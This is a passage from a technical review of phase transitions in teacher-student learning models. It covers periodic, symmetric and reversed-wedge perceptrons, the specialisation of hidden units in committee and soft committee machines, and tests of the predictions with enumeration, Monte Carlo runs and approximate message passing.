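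A moderate overlap with the teacher barely improves a student's predictions, because the student still puts most inputs into the wrong stripe or close to a boundary. For λ = 3, an overlap of 0.5 gives an error of 0.496, compared with 0.333 for a sign output. An overlap of 0.8 gives 0.43 instead of 0.20. Only students very close to the teacher predict much better than chance. The typical student therefore stays near r = 0, where most students are, until the load is large enough for the lower error of the few well-aligned students to outweigh their small number.

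Benatti and colleagues locate the transition by working out the load at which a given overlap r satisfies the saddle-point equation:

α_λ(r) = r/(4(1 − r) J_λ(r)).

The function J_λ(r) measures how much a label reveals about a small shift in the teacher's weighted sum h, given what students with overlap r already agree on. To define it, let t be the part of h that two students share, scaled to variance 1, and let ψ be the probability that a student outputs +1 given t. With the phase θ = λ√r t,

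J_λ(r) = (λ²/4) × the average over t of (∂ψ/∂θ)²/(ψ(1 − ψ)).

A solution is locally stable where the curve α_λ(r) rises with r and unstable where it falls. For small λ the curve rises for all r, and learning is smooth. For larger λ, J_λ is tiny near r = 0, about (4λ²/π²)e^(−λ²), so the curve starts very steeply. J_λ then grows quickly with r and bends the curve down, until the factor 1/(1 − r) turns it up again near r = 1. This makes the curve S-shaped, so some loads have two locally stable overlaps.

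The S-shape first appears at λ ≈ 1.944, where the rising parts of the curve meet at α ≈ 1.98 and r ≈ 0.58. Above this frequency the overlap r jumps, at α ≈ 2.36 for λ = 2.2 and at α ≈ 3.21 for λ = 3. In the jump at λ = 3, r rises from 0.006 to 0.968 and ε falls from 0.49999 to 0.19. The training error is zero on both sides of the jump, because the theory considers only students in the version space, which fit every example.

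The jump is partial because the replica formula for continuous weights contains the entropy term ½ ln(1 − r), which always keeps its maximum at r < 1. Beyond the jump the error declines smoothly and approaches 0.625/α for every λ, the same law as for the ordinary spherical perceptron. Just after the jump, the periodic student's error is already close to that of the ordinary perceptron, which is 0.17 at α = 3.21.

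The annealed count also predicts this jump, but at too low a load, because it overestimates the number of well-aligned students and is almost exact for unaligned ones. For λ = 3, comparing ½ ln(1 − r²) + α ln(1 − ε) near r = 0 with its value near the teacher gives a critical load of about 2.78 and an error of 0.26 just above it. An annealed critical load is therefore not always an upper limit, as it is in the binary perceptron, where the count is exact for the teacher but overestimates the number of wrong students.

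#### What the frequency costs

A higher frequency delays learning, but only slowly. Benatti and colleagues derive the approximation

α ln 2 − ln α ≈ ln λ − 0.05

for the critical load at large λ. It gives about 5.8 examples per weight at λ = 10 and 9.9 at λ = 100. To generalise, the student has to locate the teacher to within one stripe, which takes about ln λ nats per weight, and each label supplies at most ln 2. Raising the frequency at a fixed load therefore eventually ruins generalisation. With three examples per weight, a student with λ = 2.2 is past its jump, while one with λ = 3 still guesses at random, and both fit all their training data. The higher frequency does allow the perceptron to store more random labels.

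Binary weights reverse the effect of frequency on the critical load. *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* combines a square-wave output with ±1 weights and finds that the load above which only the teacher fits falls from 1.245 towards 1 as the frequency rises. A binary teacher takes N bits to specify at any frequency. When the stripes are narrow, a student other than the teacher can hardly predict the next label, so nearly every label supplies a full bit. With continuous weights, narrower stripes also require the student to determine the weights more precisely.

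Benatti and colleagues stress that the transition is not specifically quantum. Their circuit rotates one output qubit by an angle proportional to w · x, and the qubit's average measurement is the sine of that angle. For inputs of ±1 the circuit creates no entanglement between the input and the output, and an ordinary computer can simulate it. The transition comes from the periodic output alone, so any classical perceptron with that output has it too. The theory assumes that the student has the exact average measurement, without the random error of a finite number of measurements. The transition is a replica prediction for this model, and Benatti and colleagues say it has not yet been proved for ±1 inputs. They expect similar transitions in other quantum models dominated by high frequencies, but did the calculation only for this one. Known algorithms have difficulty with this model for a wide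 range of loads above the jump, where the poorly aligned state is still metastable.

### A continuous onset followed by a jump

The overlap can also grow continuously from zero and jump later. In the symmetric perceptron, the output depends only on whether the weighted sum h lies inside a band from −κ to κ. Researchers had mostly used this model for storage, requiring every input to fall on the same side. Catania, Decelle and Korpe (2026), in *The Symmetric Perceptron*, turned it into a teacher-student model with binary weights by labelling inputs on both sides of the band's edges. They found a continuous transition to states that overlap partly with the teacher, followed by a first-order transition to full alignment.

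The continuous onset comes from the symmetry. Reversing the sign of every weight leaves all the outputs unchanged, so w\* and −w\* fit the data equally well and only the size of the overlap matters. A label also has no average correlation with any single input component. The probability of agreement therefore contains no term proportional to r, and for small r it rises as

1 − ε ≈ p² + (1 − p)² + 4κ²g²r²,

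where p is the fraction of inputs inside the band and g is the height of the standard bell curve at κ. For κ = 1, ε is 0.433 at zero overlap and still 0.431 at r = 0.1.

Expanding the replica formula around r = 0 gives the load at which zero overlap becomes unstable:

α = p(1 − p)/(4κ²g²).

For κ = 1 the continuous transition begins at α ≈ 0.925. The jump to the teacher must come later, because with p = 0.68 a label carries at most 0.90 bits, so specifying the N binary weights takes at least 1.11 examples per weight. The annealed count gives an upper bound of 1.22 for the jump. The overlap grows slowly and is only about 0.1 at α = 1.1, so the continuous transition would be hard to see in a plot of ε. With a wider band, κ = 1.5, the onset comes at 0.77 and the jump no earlier than 1.76, so the intermediate phase is much longer.

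A narrow band removes the intermediate phase. When κ ≈ 0.674, half the inputs lie inside the band, so each label rules out, on average, half of the remaining students with zero overlap. The average number of such students that fit the data is 2^(N(1 − α)). The exponent reaches zero at α = 1, before zero overlap would become unstable at α ≈ 1.36. The student therefore learns nothing until α = 1 and then matches the teacher up to an overall sign. The same comparison suggests that the overlap starts to grow continuously before the jump only when κ exceeds roughly 0.87.

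Temperature can also remove the intermediate phase. If the training penalty is the number of errors, then in the high-temperature limit the teacher replaces the students with zero overlap as the equilibrium state at αβ = ln 2/(2p(1 − p)). Zero overlap only becomes unstable at αβ = 1/(8κ²g²), which is larger for every κ. For κ = 1 the two values are 1.60 and 2.13, so the equilibrium overlap jumps directly from zero to one at 1.60, but a student that starts at random can stay at zero overlap until 2.13. Catania and colleagues likewise find that the sequence of transitions depends on the training penalty, and that how the teacher replaces the partly aligned state affects Monte Carlo training.

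### The reversed wedge

In the reversed-wedge perceptron, the signal at small overlaps can be weaker still. This model outputs the sign of h, reversed when h lies between −γ and γ. Both γ = 0 and a very large γ give an ordinary perceptron, up to an overall sign. At intermediate γ, large and small values of |h| have opposite effects on the student, which cancel when 2e^(−γ²/2) = 1, that is, at γ = √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18.

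At this width the agreement has no term proportional to r, and it has no r² term because reversing the sign of every weight reverses the output. Zero overlap is therefore locally stable at every load. With binary weights and a student that shares the teacher's output rule, the error stays at 0.5 until α = 1 and then drops to zero. This is the largest jump possible in a model with balanced labels, and it happens at the smallest load at which the labels can carry enough bits to determine the weights. The associative memories that Thériault studied jump from zero overlap in a similar way when their neurons interact in groups of three or more.

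By contrast, a student with an ordinary sign output has zero overlap with the same teacher at the critical width, whatever the load, according to *Statistical Mechanics of Soft Margin Classifiers*. It can fit the labels perfectly only up to α = 2, the limit for random labels. Although the teacher's labels follow a fixed rule, they look random to this student. A student with weights exactly opposite to the teacher's would misclassify only 24 per cent of inputs, but the training examples give no information about that direction. If the wedge is wider, the student does turn away from the teacher as it receives more data.

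*A Simple Perceptron that Learns Non-Monotonic Rules* explains that at other widths such a student can learn something, but some error remains even with unlimited data. The paper also describes a first-order transition, in which the best possible overlap jumps when the wedge reaches a width of about 0.8. This jump occurs as the shape of the teacher's rule changes, and it does not imply that the error jumps as the number of examples grows. Comparing two reported transitions therefore requires checking which quantity is varied in each.

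### The models compared

Loads in the table are in examples per weight. Unless noted otherwise, the student has the teacher's architecture, the labels contain no noise and T = 0.

| Model | Weights | Output | Kind of transition | Critical load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical perceptron | Continuous | Sign | None | – |
| Binary perceptron | ±1 | Sign | First-order, to zero error | 1.245 |
| Linear perceptron | Continuous | Weighted sum | Continuous, to zero error | 1 |
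| Linear-output binary perceptron, T > 0 | ±1 | Weighted sum | First-order and partial below T ≈ 0.40, none above | 0.63 at T = 0.2 (annealed) |
| Token perceptron, continuous embeddings | Continuous | Direction in d dimensions | Continuous, to zero error | 1/(d − 1) |
| Periodic perceptron | Continuous | Square wave of frequency λ | None below λ ≈ 1.944, first-order and partial above | 3.21 at λ = 3 |
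| Square-wave perceptron | ±1 | Square wave | First-order, to zero error | 1.245 at low frequency, 1 at high frequency |
| Symmetric perceptron, κ = 1 | ±1 | Inside or outside a band | Continuous onset, then first-order to zero error | 0.925, then between 1.11 and 1.22 |
| Reversed wedge, γ ≈ 1.18 | ±1 | Sign, reversed for small h | First-order, from 0.5 to zero error | 1 |
| Sign-output student of the same reversed-wedge teacher | Continuous | Sign | None, error stays at 0.5 | – |

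## Networks with hidden units

Networks with a layer of hidden units can undergo a transition that does not occur in single-layer models. At a critical load, hidden units that had all computed nearly the same function begin to compute different ones.

Each of the K hidden units is a perceptron with its own weight vector and an output of +1 or −1. A committee machine outputs the majority vote of its hidden units. A parity machine outputs their product, so flipping any one hidden unit's output reverses the result. Training changes only the weights between the inputs and the hidden units. In a tree architecture, each hidden unit receives its own N/K inputs, so the machine has N weights. In a fully connected architecture, every hidden unit receives all N inputs, so there are NK weights and the load is α = P/(NK).

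### Trees

Tree committees behave much like single perceptrons. Schwarze and Hertz (1992), in *Statistical Mechanics of Learning in a Large Committee Machine*, found that with continuous weights the generalisation error falls in inverse proportion to the load at large loads. With ±1 weights the error drops discontinuously to zero, and the poorly generalising state remains metastable over a wide range of loads above the transition.

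Tree parity machines are different. If every student unit has overlap r with its teacher unit, the error is

ε = ½ [1 − ((2/π) arcsin r)^K].

For K = 1 the generalisation error is the perceptron's arccos(r)/π. For K = 3, an overlap of 0.5 still gives an error of 0.48. At small r the probability of agreement rises only as r^K. The test for single-layer models therefore implies that learning with two hidden units and continuous weights starts at a finite load, and that with three or more hidden units it can start only with a jump. For two units, an expansion of the replica formula gives a critical load of π²/8 ≈ 1.23. Below the critical load the student fits all its examples but does no better than chance on new ones. Schottky and Krey call the delayed start an "Aha effect". They find that far above the critical load, the error of every noise-free tree machine they consider approaches 0.625/α,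 however the machine combines its hidden outputs.

Schottky and Krey find that flipped labels mostly shift these transitions without removing them, and again often have the same effect as a smaller load. For the two-unit parity machine, if a fraction p of the labels is wrong and the student's temperature matches the noise, the critical load is π²/8 divided by (1 − 2p)². With 10 per cent of labels wrong, it rises from 1.23 to 1.93.

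### Interchangeable hidden units

In a fully connected network, exchanging two hidden units together with their weights leaves the output unchanged. A teacher with five hidden units therefore has 120 equivalent copies among the possible students. With few examples, each hidden unit of a typical student resembles all the teacher's units equally, so the student is not close to any of these copies. With more examples, each student unit aligns with one teacher unit, a change that physicists call specialisation.

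Two overlaps describe the student's state: r, between a student unit and its own teacher unit, and r′, between a student unit and any other teacher unit. In the symmetric state r = r′, and both are of order 1/K in a large network. In the specialised state r is larger than r′.

Specialisation needs far more data than the first improvement in the error. A symmetric student learns only the sum of the teacher's weight vectors, which consists of N numbers, so its error levels off once P is a sufficiently large multiple of N. When K is large, a single perceptron with the summed weights still disagrees with the committee on about 20.6 per cent of inputs. To do better, the student must determine the NK weights separately, which takes a number of examples proportional to NK. With 1,000 inputs and 20 hidden units, the error levels off after thousands of examples and starts to fall again only after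 tens of thousands, so learning appears to have finished if the curve stops at thousands.

Schwarze and Hertz, in *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*, calculated both stages with the replica method in 1993. They took N and K to infinity, with K much smaller than N. When P is proportional to N, the error approaches a plateau, whose height falls as the temperature rises. When P is proportional to NK, a first-order transition occurs for both ±1 and continuous weights. With ±1 weights, every student unit becomes identical to its teacher unit at the transition. With continuous weights, each student unit only comes close to its teacher unit, and the remaining error declines as a power of the load. In both cases the symmetric state stays metastable however many examples per weight there are. Hertz and Schwarze (1993), in *Generalization in large committee machines*, had already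 found the same general picture with the annealed average, which puts the transitions at considerably different loads from the replica method.

In Monte Carlo simulations with ±1 weights, 99 inputs and 5 or 15 hidden units, low-temperature runs stayed trapped in the metastable state, on the plateau, even after passing the predicted transition. The runs followed the theory only at higher temperatures.

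A second experiment used ordinary backpropagation on a smooth version of the committee, with 45 inputs and three hidden units. The error, averaged over 50 runs, first levelled off and then fell smoothly to zero. The fall was smooth because the average combined runs that had found a specialised solution with runs still stuck in the symmetric one. The mean can therefore hide a jump that would be visible in plots of individual runs.

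### Sigmoid and ReLU units

Most later work uses the soft committee machine, in which each hidden unit applies a smooth or piecewise linear activation function g to its weighted sum. The output is the sum of these values divided by √K. Because the output is a real number, the error is now half the average squared difference between student and teacher. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* (Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr) solved this model at high temperature for an S-shaped (sigmoid) activation function. *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks* (Oostwal, Straat and Biehl, 2019) compared the sigmoid with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs x for positive x and zero otherwise. The critical values below are values of αβ, the relevant product at high temperature.

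| Activation | Hidden units K | Transition | Critical αβ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 2 | Continuous | 23.7 |
| Sigmoid | 5 | First-order | 46.6 |
| Sigmoid | Large | First-order | 69.1 |
| ReLU | 2 | Continuous | 6.1 |
| ReLU | 10 | Continuous | 6.2 |
| ReLU | Large | Continuous | 2π ≈ 6.28 |

Oostwal and colleagues warn that the lower critical values for ReLU are not evidence of faster learning, because rescaling an activation function changes its critical value. Rescaling does not change the order of the transition.

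With two hidden units, exchanging r and r′ amounts to exchanging the student's two units, so the states r > r′ and r < r′ are equivalent and the student can move gradually into either. With three or more units, the two states differ and the transition can be discontinuous.

For large K, the order of the transition follows from the shape of the activation function g. Any g can be split into a constant, a linear term and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the input. The sum of the hidden units' linear terms depends on the weight vectors only through their sum, so a symmetric student can reproduce it, but not the remainders. The plateau error is the variance of the remainder, which is 1/3 − 1/π ≈ 0.015 for the sigmoid and 1/4 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.091 for ReLU. Untrained students have errors of about 0.33 and 0.34 respectively.

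Once the straight-line parts match, the exponent per weight is

½ ln(1 − r²) − αβ [c(1) − c(r)],

where c(r) is the average product of the remainders of two units with overlap r. The sigmoid's remainder is odd, meaning that it changes sign with x, and c(r) therefore starts with r³. As in a parity machine with three hidden units, the student can then leave the symmetric state only by a jump. The sign function in Schwarze and Hertz's committee is odd too. ReLU equals x/2 + |x|/2, so its remainder is even and c(r) starts with r². The symmetric state then becomes unstable at

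αβ = 1/a²,

where a is the average of the second derivative g″ over inputs that follow a bell curve. For ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, a is the height of the bell curve there, 0.399, and 1/a² is 2π.

The same formula works for the GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. It gives 5.58 for the standard slope, which agrees with the result of Richert, Straat and colleagues (2023) in *Layered Neural Networks with GELU Activation, a Statistical Mechanics Analysis*. They found a continuous transition for every slope. The GELU curve is not convex, so convexity cannot explain why ReLU's transition is continuous. They also mixed GELU with a sigmoid and found that even a small sigmoid part makes the transition first-order. The mixture adds an r³ term to c(r), which causes a state with positive r to become favoured slightly before the symmetric state becomes unstable. The jump is small if the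 sigmoid part is small, and a simulation could easily miss it.

Even for a pure sigmoid, the jump is easy to overlook on a plot of the whole learning curve. At αβ = 69.1 the overlap rises from nearly zero to about 0.75, but the error drops only from 0.015 to 0.009, a change of less than 2 per cent of its value at the start of the curve.

#### What happens to the poor state

When K is large, the sigmoid student's specialised state first appears at αβ ≈ 61, and the symmetric state persists until αβ = 4πK. For K = 5 this limit is 62.8, while the transition is at 46.6. Biehl and colleagues took 4πK to be the point beyond which the student is no longer trapped. Oostwal and colleagues later found that the symmetric state then turns into an "anti-specialised" one, with r smaller than r′. This state generalises poorly and remains locally stable at every higher load, so more data alone does not remove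 the trap.

ReLU networks also have an anti-specialised state, in which a student unit points in exactly the opposite direction to its teacher unit. For large K this state generalises as well as the specialised one, because max(0, x) = x + max(0, −x) and the other student units can together supply the missing x.

Oostwal and colleagues checked both cases with Monte Carlo runs on networks of 50 inputs and four hidden units at T = 1. They started each run with a slight bias towards one of the two states, because waiting for a network to reach both would have taken too long. The two states had similar errors in the ReLU networks but clearly different errors in the sigmoid networks. The runs confirm that the competing states exist, but biased starts cannot locate the equilibrium transition between them.

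### Lower temperatures

Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, extended the ReLU result to all temperatures with the replica method. For large K, the critical load is

α = 2πT + (π − 2)/2.

The transition stays continuous and occurs at 2π(T + 0.091) examples per weight, where 0.091 is the plateau error. At T = 0 this is about 0.57. The part of the teacher's output that a symmetric student can't reproduce thus acts like additional temperature. Near the transition, r grows as the square root of the distance from the critical load and the error falls linearly, so the learning curve has a kink.

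The same treatment applies to noise in real-valued labels. When the student's temperature equals the noise variance, T = σ², a variance of 0.1 raises the critical load from 0.57 to 1.20.

Afanah and Rosenow assumed replica symmetry and did not test whether it is stable. Their formula is most reliable at high temperature, where it agrees with the annealed calculation.

### A theory for narrow networks

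Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden-layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, developed a replica theory for general activation functions in narrow networks, where K is large but much smaller than N. They train the students with a weight-decay penalty of strength λ instead of fixing the length of the weight vectors. They note that Citton, Richert and Biehl also treated general activation functions in 2025, using an approximation for very large data sets. That group expands the activation function in Hermite polynomials, which separate its linear, quadratic and higher-order parts. The group had already applied this method to on-line gradient descent in *On-line Learning Dynamics in Layered Neural Networks with Arbitrary Activation Functions* (2024).

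The theory of Pérez Ortiz and colleagues uses three K × K tables of overlaps. One compares the student's hidden units with the teacher's, another compares two students trained independently on the same data, and the third compares the hidden units of one student with each other. Each table has one value on its diagonal and another everywhere else, so six numbers describe the network. They distinguish three states:

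- In the symmetric state, neither two students nor student and teacher match unit by unit.
- In the specialised state, both pairs match.
- In the memorisation state, two students match each other but not the teacher. The data have fixed the roles of the hidden units, and the roles are wrong.

For quadratic units with K = 10, β = 10 and λ = 0.1, only the symmetric state exists below about 0.7 examples per weight. Two other states appear at that value, and one of them, the specialised state, dominates from there upward.

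#### Comparison with training

Pérez Ortiz and colleagues tested the theory on networks with 500 inputs and 10 hidden units, 5,000 weights in all. They used plain gradient descent and Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to gradient descent to imitate a chosen temperature. At β = 10 the measured errors and overlaps agreed well with the theory, with a continuous transition for ReLU and a first-order one for the sigmoid. In the sigmoid network, Langevin runs that started near the teacher followed the specialised branch from its spinodal upwards, but runs that started from random weights reached that branch only at a higher load than the predicted transition.

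Plain gradient descent also specialised late, at about 2.3 examples per weight for ReLU and 2.5 for the sigmoid, or 11,500 and 12,500 examples. Both loads are well above the theoretical transition and far above one example per weight, the load at which the best possible error in theory becomes zero. Before specialising, gradient descent reached the theoretical error of the memorisation state, although it is not guaranteed to find a typical minimum of the training loss.

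These figures come from one data set per setting, so they don't show how much the load varies between data sets. Some low-temperature runs that started near the teacher had a smaller error than the best possible one, which cannot happen in equilibrium in a large network. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues attribute this to the starting point and slow relaxation, so those runs are weak evidence about the equilibrium curve.

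The memorisation state also affects the best strength of weight decay. For a sigmoid network with very slightly noisy labels, strong weight decay is best at small loads because it keeps the student in the symmetric state, which generalises better than the memorisation state. Once there is enough data for the student to specialise, strong weight decay prevents it from doing so, and the best strength drops abruptly. Someone who tunes weight decay on a small data set and keeps that setting after collecting more data could therefore miss the transition.

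#### Is the ReLU transition always continuous?

At very low temperature, Pérez Ortiz and colleagues find a first-order transition for ReLU as well, whereas Afanah and Rosenow find a continuous one at every temperature. The two calculations choose the student differently. Afanah and Rosenow fix the length of each weight vector and draw a random student that fits the training data, while Pérez Ortiz and colleagues minimise the training loss plus the weight-decay penalty.

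The penalty may well explain the difference. In the Gibbs distribution, weight decay acts as an assumption about the teacher's weights, which is correct when βλ = 1. The run with β = 10 and λ = 0.1, where the ReLU transition was continuous, met this condition. In the low-temperature calculation, λ stayed at 0.01 while β went to infinity, so the assumed weights were much smaller than the teacher's. No one has yet tested this explanation by varying the penalty and the temperature separately. A prediction for ReLU should therefore state how training limits the size of the weights.

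#### Wider networks

Some results change when the number of hidden units K grows in proportion to the number of inputs N, rather than staying small. For a sigmoid, Pérez Ortiz and colleagues found the same best possible error in both cases, including the same specialisation transition. For ReLU, *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* finds, using the annealed average, that the transition near αβ = 2π disappears when K is comparable to N, and the error then falls smoothly.

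*Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) predicts that wide networks with quadratic units specialise only if their weights are discrete. When the output weights are equal, this is because rotating the hidden weight vectors among themselves leaves the sum of squares unchanged, and continuous weights allow any such rotation. For activation functions with components above quadratic order, the paper predicts a transition even with Gaussian weights. ReLU has such components, so this seems to conflict with the annealed prediction, which is the less reliable of the two at low temperature. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) also finds that the transition can be absent, continuous or sharp, depending on the activation function.

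### Specialisation in small trained networks

Müller, Finke and colleagues, in *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves*, looked for specialisation in networks much closer to practical ones, with up to 256 parameters and 32,768 training examples. The networks had sigmoid hidden units and several outputs that gave class probabilities. Each training label was drawn at random from the teacher's probabilities, so the labels were noisy. Müller and colleagues trained the students by conjugate gradient descent and averaged the results over 128 to 512 training sets for a single teacher.

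Standard statistical theory predicts that, with enough data, the excess error is m/(2P), where m is the number of parameters and P is the number of training examples. For a network with eight inputs, eight hidden units, four outputs and 108 parameters, a plot of the error against 1/P should therefore have a slope of 54. With few examples, the slope was only 24, as if the network had 48 parameters. Near 400 examples, or 3.7 per parameter, the error began to fall faster than 1/P. Above about 3,000 examples, it followed the predicted law, with a measured slope of 57.

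Müller and colleagues attribute the bend to specialisation. To check this, they matched each student unit with a teacher unit so as to maximise the total overlap, which rose from 0.35 at 100 examples to 0.9 at 8,000. The value of 0.35 overstates the resemblance, because the best of 40,320 possible matchings gives a positive overlap even for unrelated networks. The overlap rose gradually, but with only eight inputs a first-order transition would also be smoothed out. The experiment therefore supports specialisation but cannot determine the order of the transition.

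The students' initial weights affected their final error only when there were many examples. With few examples, students that started at the teacher's weights reached the same error as students that started at random, so the symmetric solution attracted both. With many examples, random starts led to a somewhat worse minimum, though the error still fell as m/(2P). Müller and colleagues expect that methods for choosing a network's size will perform poorly near the bend in the learning curve if they assume the curve is smooth.

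## Testing the prediction with algorithms and simulations

The replica calculation predicts the binary perceptron's jump at α ≈ 1.245 for an infinitely large network and a student drawn at random from the version space. Simulated networks are finite, and most algorithms do not draw students at random, so a measured learning curve can differ from the predicted one even if the prediction is correct.

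### Checking every student

The most direct test is exhaustive enumeration. A computer draws a teacher and P examples, checks all 2^N students, discards those that make a training error, and averages the generalisation error of the rest. The result is exact for that training set because it doesn't depend on a search that could get stuck. But each additional weight doubles the work, and with 32 weights there are 4.3 billion students to check. Haussler and colleagues mention enumerations up to that size, with results consistent with a jump at 1.245.

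A jump is hard to recognise in a network with only 32 weights, because students very close to the teacher can still fit the data, leaving no gap around it. With 40 examples (α = 1.25), the average number of students that fit is 0.26 for those with one wrong weight, 0.45 for two and 0.73 for three, rising to about 1.3 for six. With 1,000 weights and 1,250 examples, the average number with one wrong weight is only about 10^−8.

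The transition also occurs at slightly different values of α for different training sets. The logarithm of the number of students that fit a training set adds up contributions from all the examples, so it varies between training sets by order √N. Near the transition, this logarithm falls by about 0.4N per unit of α, so the α at which the last wrong students disappear varies by order 1/√N. Averaging over training sets therefore turns the jump in generalisation error into a steep slope. A network with a hundred times as many weights should have a slope about ten times as steep.

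Two checks help to distinguish a blurred jump from a steep curve. If there is a jump, the averaged curve should keep getting steeper as N grows, and a histogram of the errors from individual training sets near the critical load should have two peaks, one at zero and one near a quarter, with fewer cases between them in larger networks. At a continuous transition, the histogram has a single peak that moves as the load changes.

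### Monte Carlo runs from two starting points

Larger networks have too many possible students to list, so simulations sample them. A Monte Carlo program starts with some student and repeatedly picks one of its weights at random. It flips the weight if this does not increase the number of training errors. If the flip would add ΔE errors, the program accepts it with probability exp(−βΔE). After enough steps, the program visits each student with its Gibbs probability.

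The number of steps needed can be extremely large. At zero temperature, a program that reaches a typical student that fits the examples can't leave it, because the student is isolated and flipping any weight adds an error. Simulations therefore run at a positive temperature, as the early ones by Seung and colleagues did, or lower the temperature gradually. In a large network, a run that starts from random weights then gets stuck in the metastable state, which is the main reason the measured jump can come later than predicted.

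One way to check whether a simulation has reached equilibrium is to run it twice on the same training set, once from random weights and once from the teacher's weights. If both runs settle at the same overlap with the teacher, they have probably reached equilibrium. If they settle at different overlaps, both states are locally stable, and the runs don't show which one dominates. The run from the teacher is needed for this comparison, but it isn't evidence of learning, because the teacher is locally stable at every load.

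One can still find the equilibrium transition without waiting for a run to cross it, using the free entropy φ. At zero temperature, φ is the logarithm of the number of students that fit the training data, divided by the number of weights. At β = 0 all students count equally and φ = ln 2. As β increases, φ falls at a rate equal to α times the training error. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (Malatesta, Passalacqua and Zecchina, 2026) also uses this relation. One can therefore measure the training error at a series of temperatures, starting from a very high one, and add up the resulting decreases in φ. The teacher makes no errors, so its φ is zero at every temperature, and the transition occurs where the students' φ has also fallen to zero, a total decrease of ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

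The method can be checked in the high-temperature limit, where the training error falls from 0.5 to 0.30 as αβ rises from 0 to 1.70. The average training error over this range is about 0.41, and 0.41 × 1.70 ≈ 0.69. The method fails when the poorly generalising state becomes glassy, because the measured training errors are then no longer equilibrium values.

### Approximate message passing

Approximate message passing (AMP) is an algorithm whose progress the theory can predict step by step. For each weight it keeps a number a_i between −1 and 1, which estimates the average of that weight over all fitting students. A value of 0.8, for instance, means that the weight is +1 in about 90 per cent of them. The a_i start near zero, and each iteration has three steps:

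1. For each example, AMP predicts the teacher's weighted sum from the current a_i. The prediction is M = Σ a_i x_i/√N minus a correction, and its variance is V = Σ x_i²(1 − a_i²)/N.
2. It compares this prediction with the label by calculating g, the rate at which the log-probability of the label changes with M. If the label confirms a confident prediction, g is close to zero. If the label contradicts it, g is large.
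3. For each weight, it adds up the evidence from all the examples, h_i = Σ x_i g/√N plus another correction, and sets the new a_i to tanh(h_i).

The corrections are necessary because each a_i influences every g, and the g values then affect the next estimate of the same weight. Without them, AMP would use its earlier estimate of a weight as new evidence about that weight. The number of operations per iteration is proportional to PN, so AMP is practical for networks with thousands of weights.

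In a large network, h_i equals r̂ times the teacher's weight plus Gaussian noise of variance r̂. Averaging tanh(h_i) over the noise gives the new overlap r between the a_i and the teacher. This step is the saddle-point equation from the replica calculation that contains the tanh, and the other saddle-point equation gives the next r̂ from r. Each iteration of AMP therefore changes the overlap in the same way as one round of solving these equations by repeated substitution. Describing AMP by this single changing number is called state evolution.

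At α = 1.3, for example, r rises from 0 to 0.49, 0.62 and 0.67 in the first three iterations and settles at about 0.73. This is the metastable solution, although the teacher already dominates at this load. Above α ≈ 1.492, the metastable solution no longer exists, and the same iteration continues to r = 1. All the a_i then equal ±1, so AMP returns the teacher.

Even when α is above 1.492, the iteration slows down near r = 0.89, where the metastable solution used to be. The number of iterations needed to get past this point grows roughly as 1/√(α − 1.492) as α falls towards 1.492. A program that stops after a fixed number of iterations will therefore place the jump at a slightly too high value of α.

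### Enough data but no known efficient algorithm

The binary perceptron has a hard phase at loads between 1.245 and 1.492. The data there determine the teacher, but AMP does not find it from a random start. The only known way to be sure of finding it is a search that takes exponential time, such as an exhaustive search. With 10,000 weights, about 12,450 examples are enough to identify the teacher, while AMP needs about 14,920, or 20 per cent more.

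AMP still learns a good deal in the hard phase. At α = 1.3, a typical student in the metastable state has an error of 0.24, while the averaged student that AMP calculates has an error of about 0.17. Rounding each a_i to +1 or −1 gives a binary student with about 9 per cent of its weights wrong and an error of about 0.20. This student makes some training errors, because only the teacher fits all the data.

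In other models, the hard phase can be much wider. For the periodic perceptron with continuous weights, Benatti and colleagues find that AMP from an uninformed start stays in the poorly aligned state beyond the equilibrium jump. This state persists up to a load that grows roughly as e^(λ²)/λ⁴, where λ is the frequency. At λ = 3, their formulas give a limit of about 48 examples per weight, compared with 3.21 for the jump.

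*Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* finds the same contrast for binary weights. As the stripes become narrower, the load at which the data determine the teacher falls to 1, while the load that AMP needs grows without limit. The paper also covers the reversed wedge, where AMP needs about 0.68/|γ − 1.18| examples per weight when the wedge parameter γ is close to its critical value of 1.18, or about 7 at γ = 1.28. Simulations with 5,000 weights, averaged over 20 training sets per point, agreed with the calculated threshold.

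In an ordinary perceptron, the average of the inputs labelled +1 points slightly towards the teacher, so AMP produces some overlap with the teacher even in its first iteration. At the critical wedge width, neither this average nor the correlations between pairs of input components contain any information about the teacher, so AMP stays at zero overlap at any finite load.

### Students that fit the data

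Below α = 1.245 no algorithm can identify the teacher, because exponentially many other students fit the data equally well. An algorithm can still try to find one student that fits. Plain AMP is poorly suited to this because it averages over many students, and rounding the average usually gives a student with training errors.

Reinforcement, which Braunstein and Zecchina introduced in 2006 for a closely related algorithm, belief propagation, solves this problem. In each iteration, reinforced AMP adds a multiple ρ_t of the previous h_i to the new one. The multiple, ρ_t = 1 − (1 − ρ)^t, rises gradually from 0 towards 1 at a speed set by ρ. This strengthens weak preferences for +1 or −1 until the a_i describe a single student. In the teacher-student problem, reinforced AMP finds students with no training errors up to a load of about 1.15.

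From about 1.15 to 1.492, no known efficient algorithm finds a student that fits all the data, although exponentially many such students exist up to 1.245.

Typical fitting students are isolated at every positive load, so it is surprising that algorithms find any. Physicists once took this isolation to mean that no efficient algorithm could find fitting students. According to *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026), an algorithm Kim and Roche published in 1998 was already a counterexample for random labels at low loads.

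The accepted explanation is that successful algorithms find atypical students. A small minority of fitting students lie in dense regions, with many other fitting students nearby. A random draw almost never lands in such a region, but an algorithm that moves gradually through weight space can reach one. For random labels, Gong and Li proved that students with exponentially many fitting neighbours make up only an exponentially small fraction of all fitting students.

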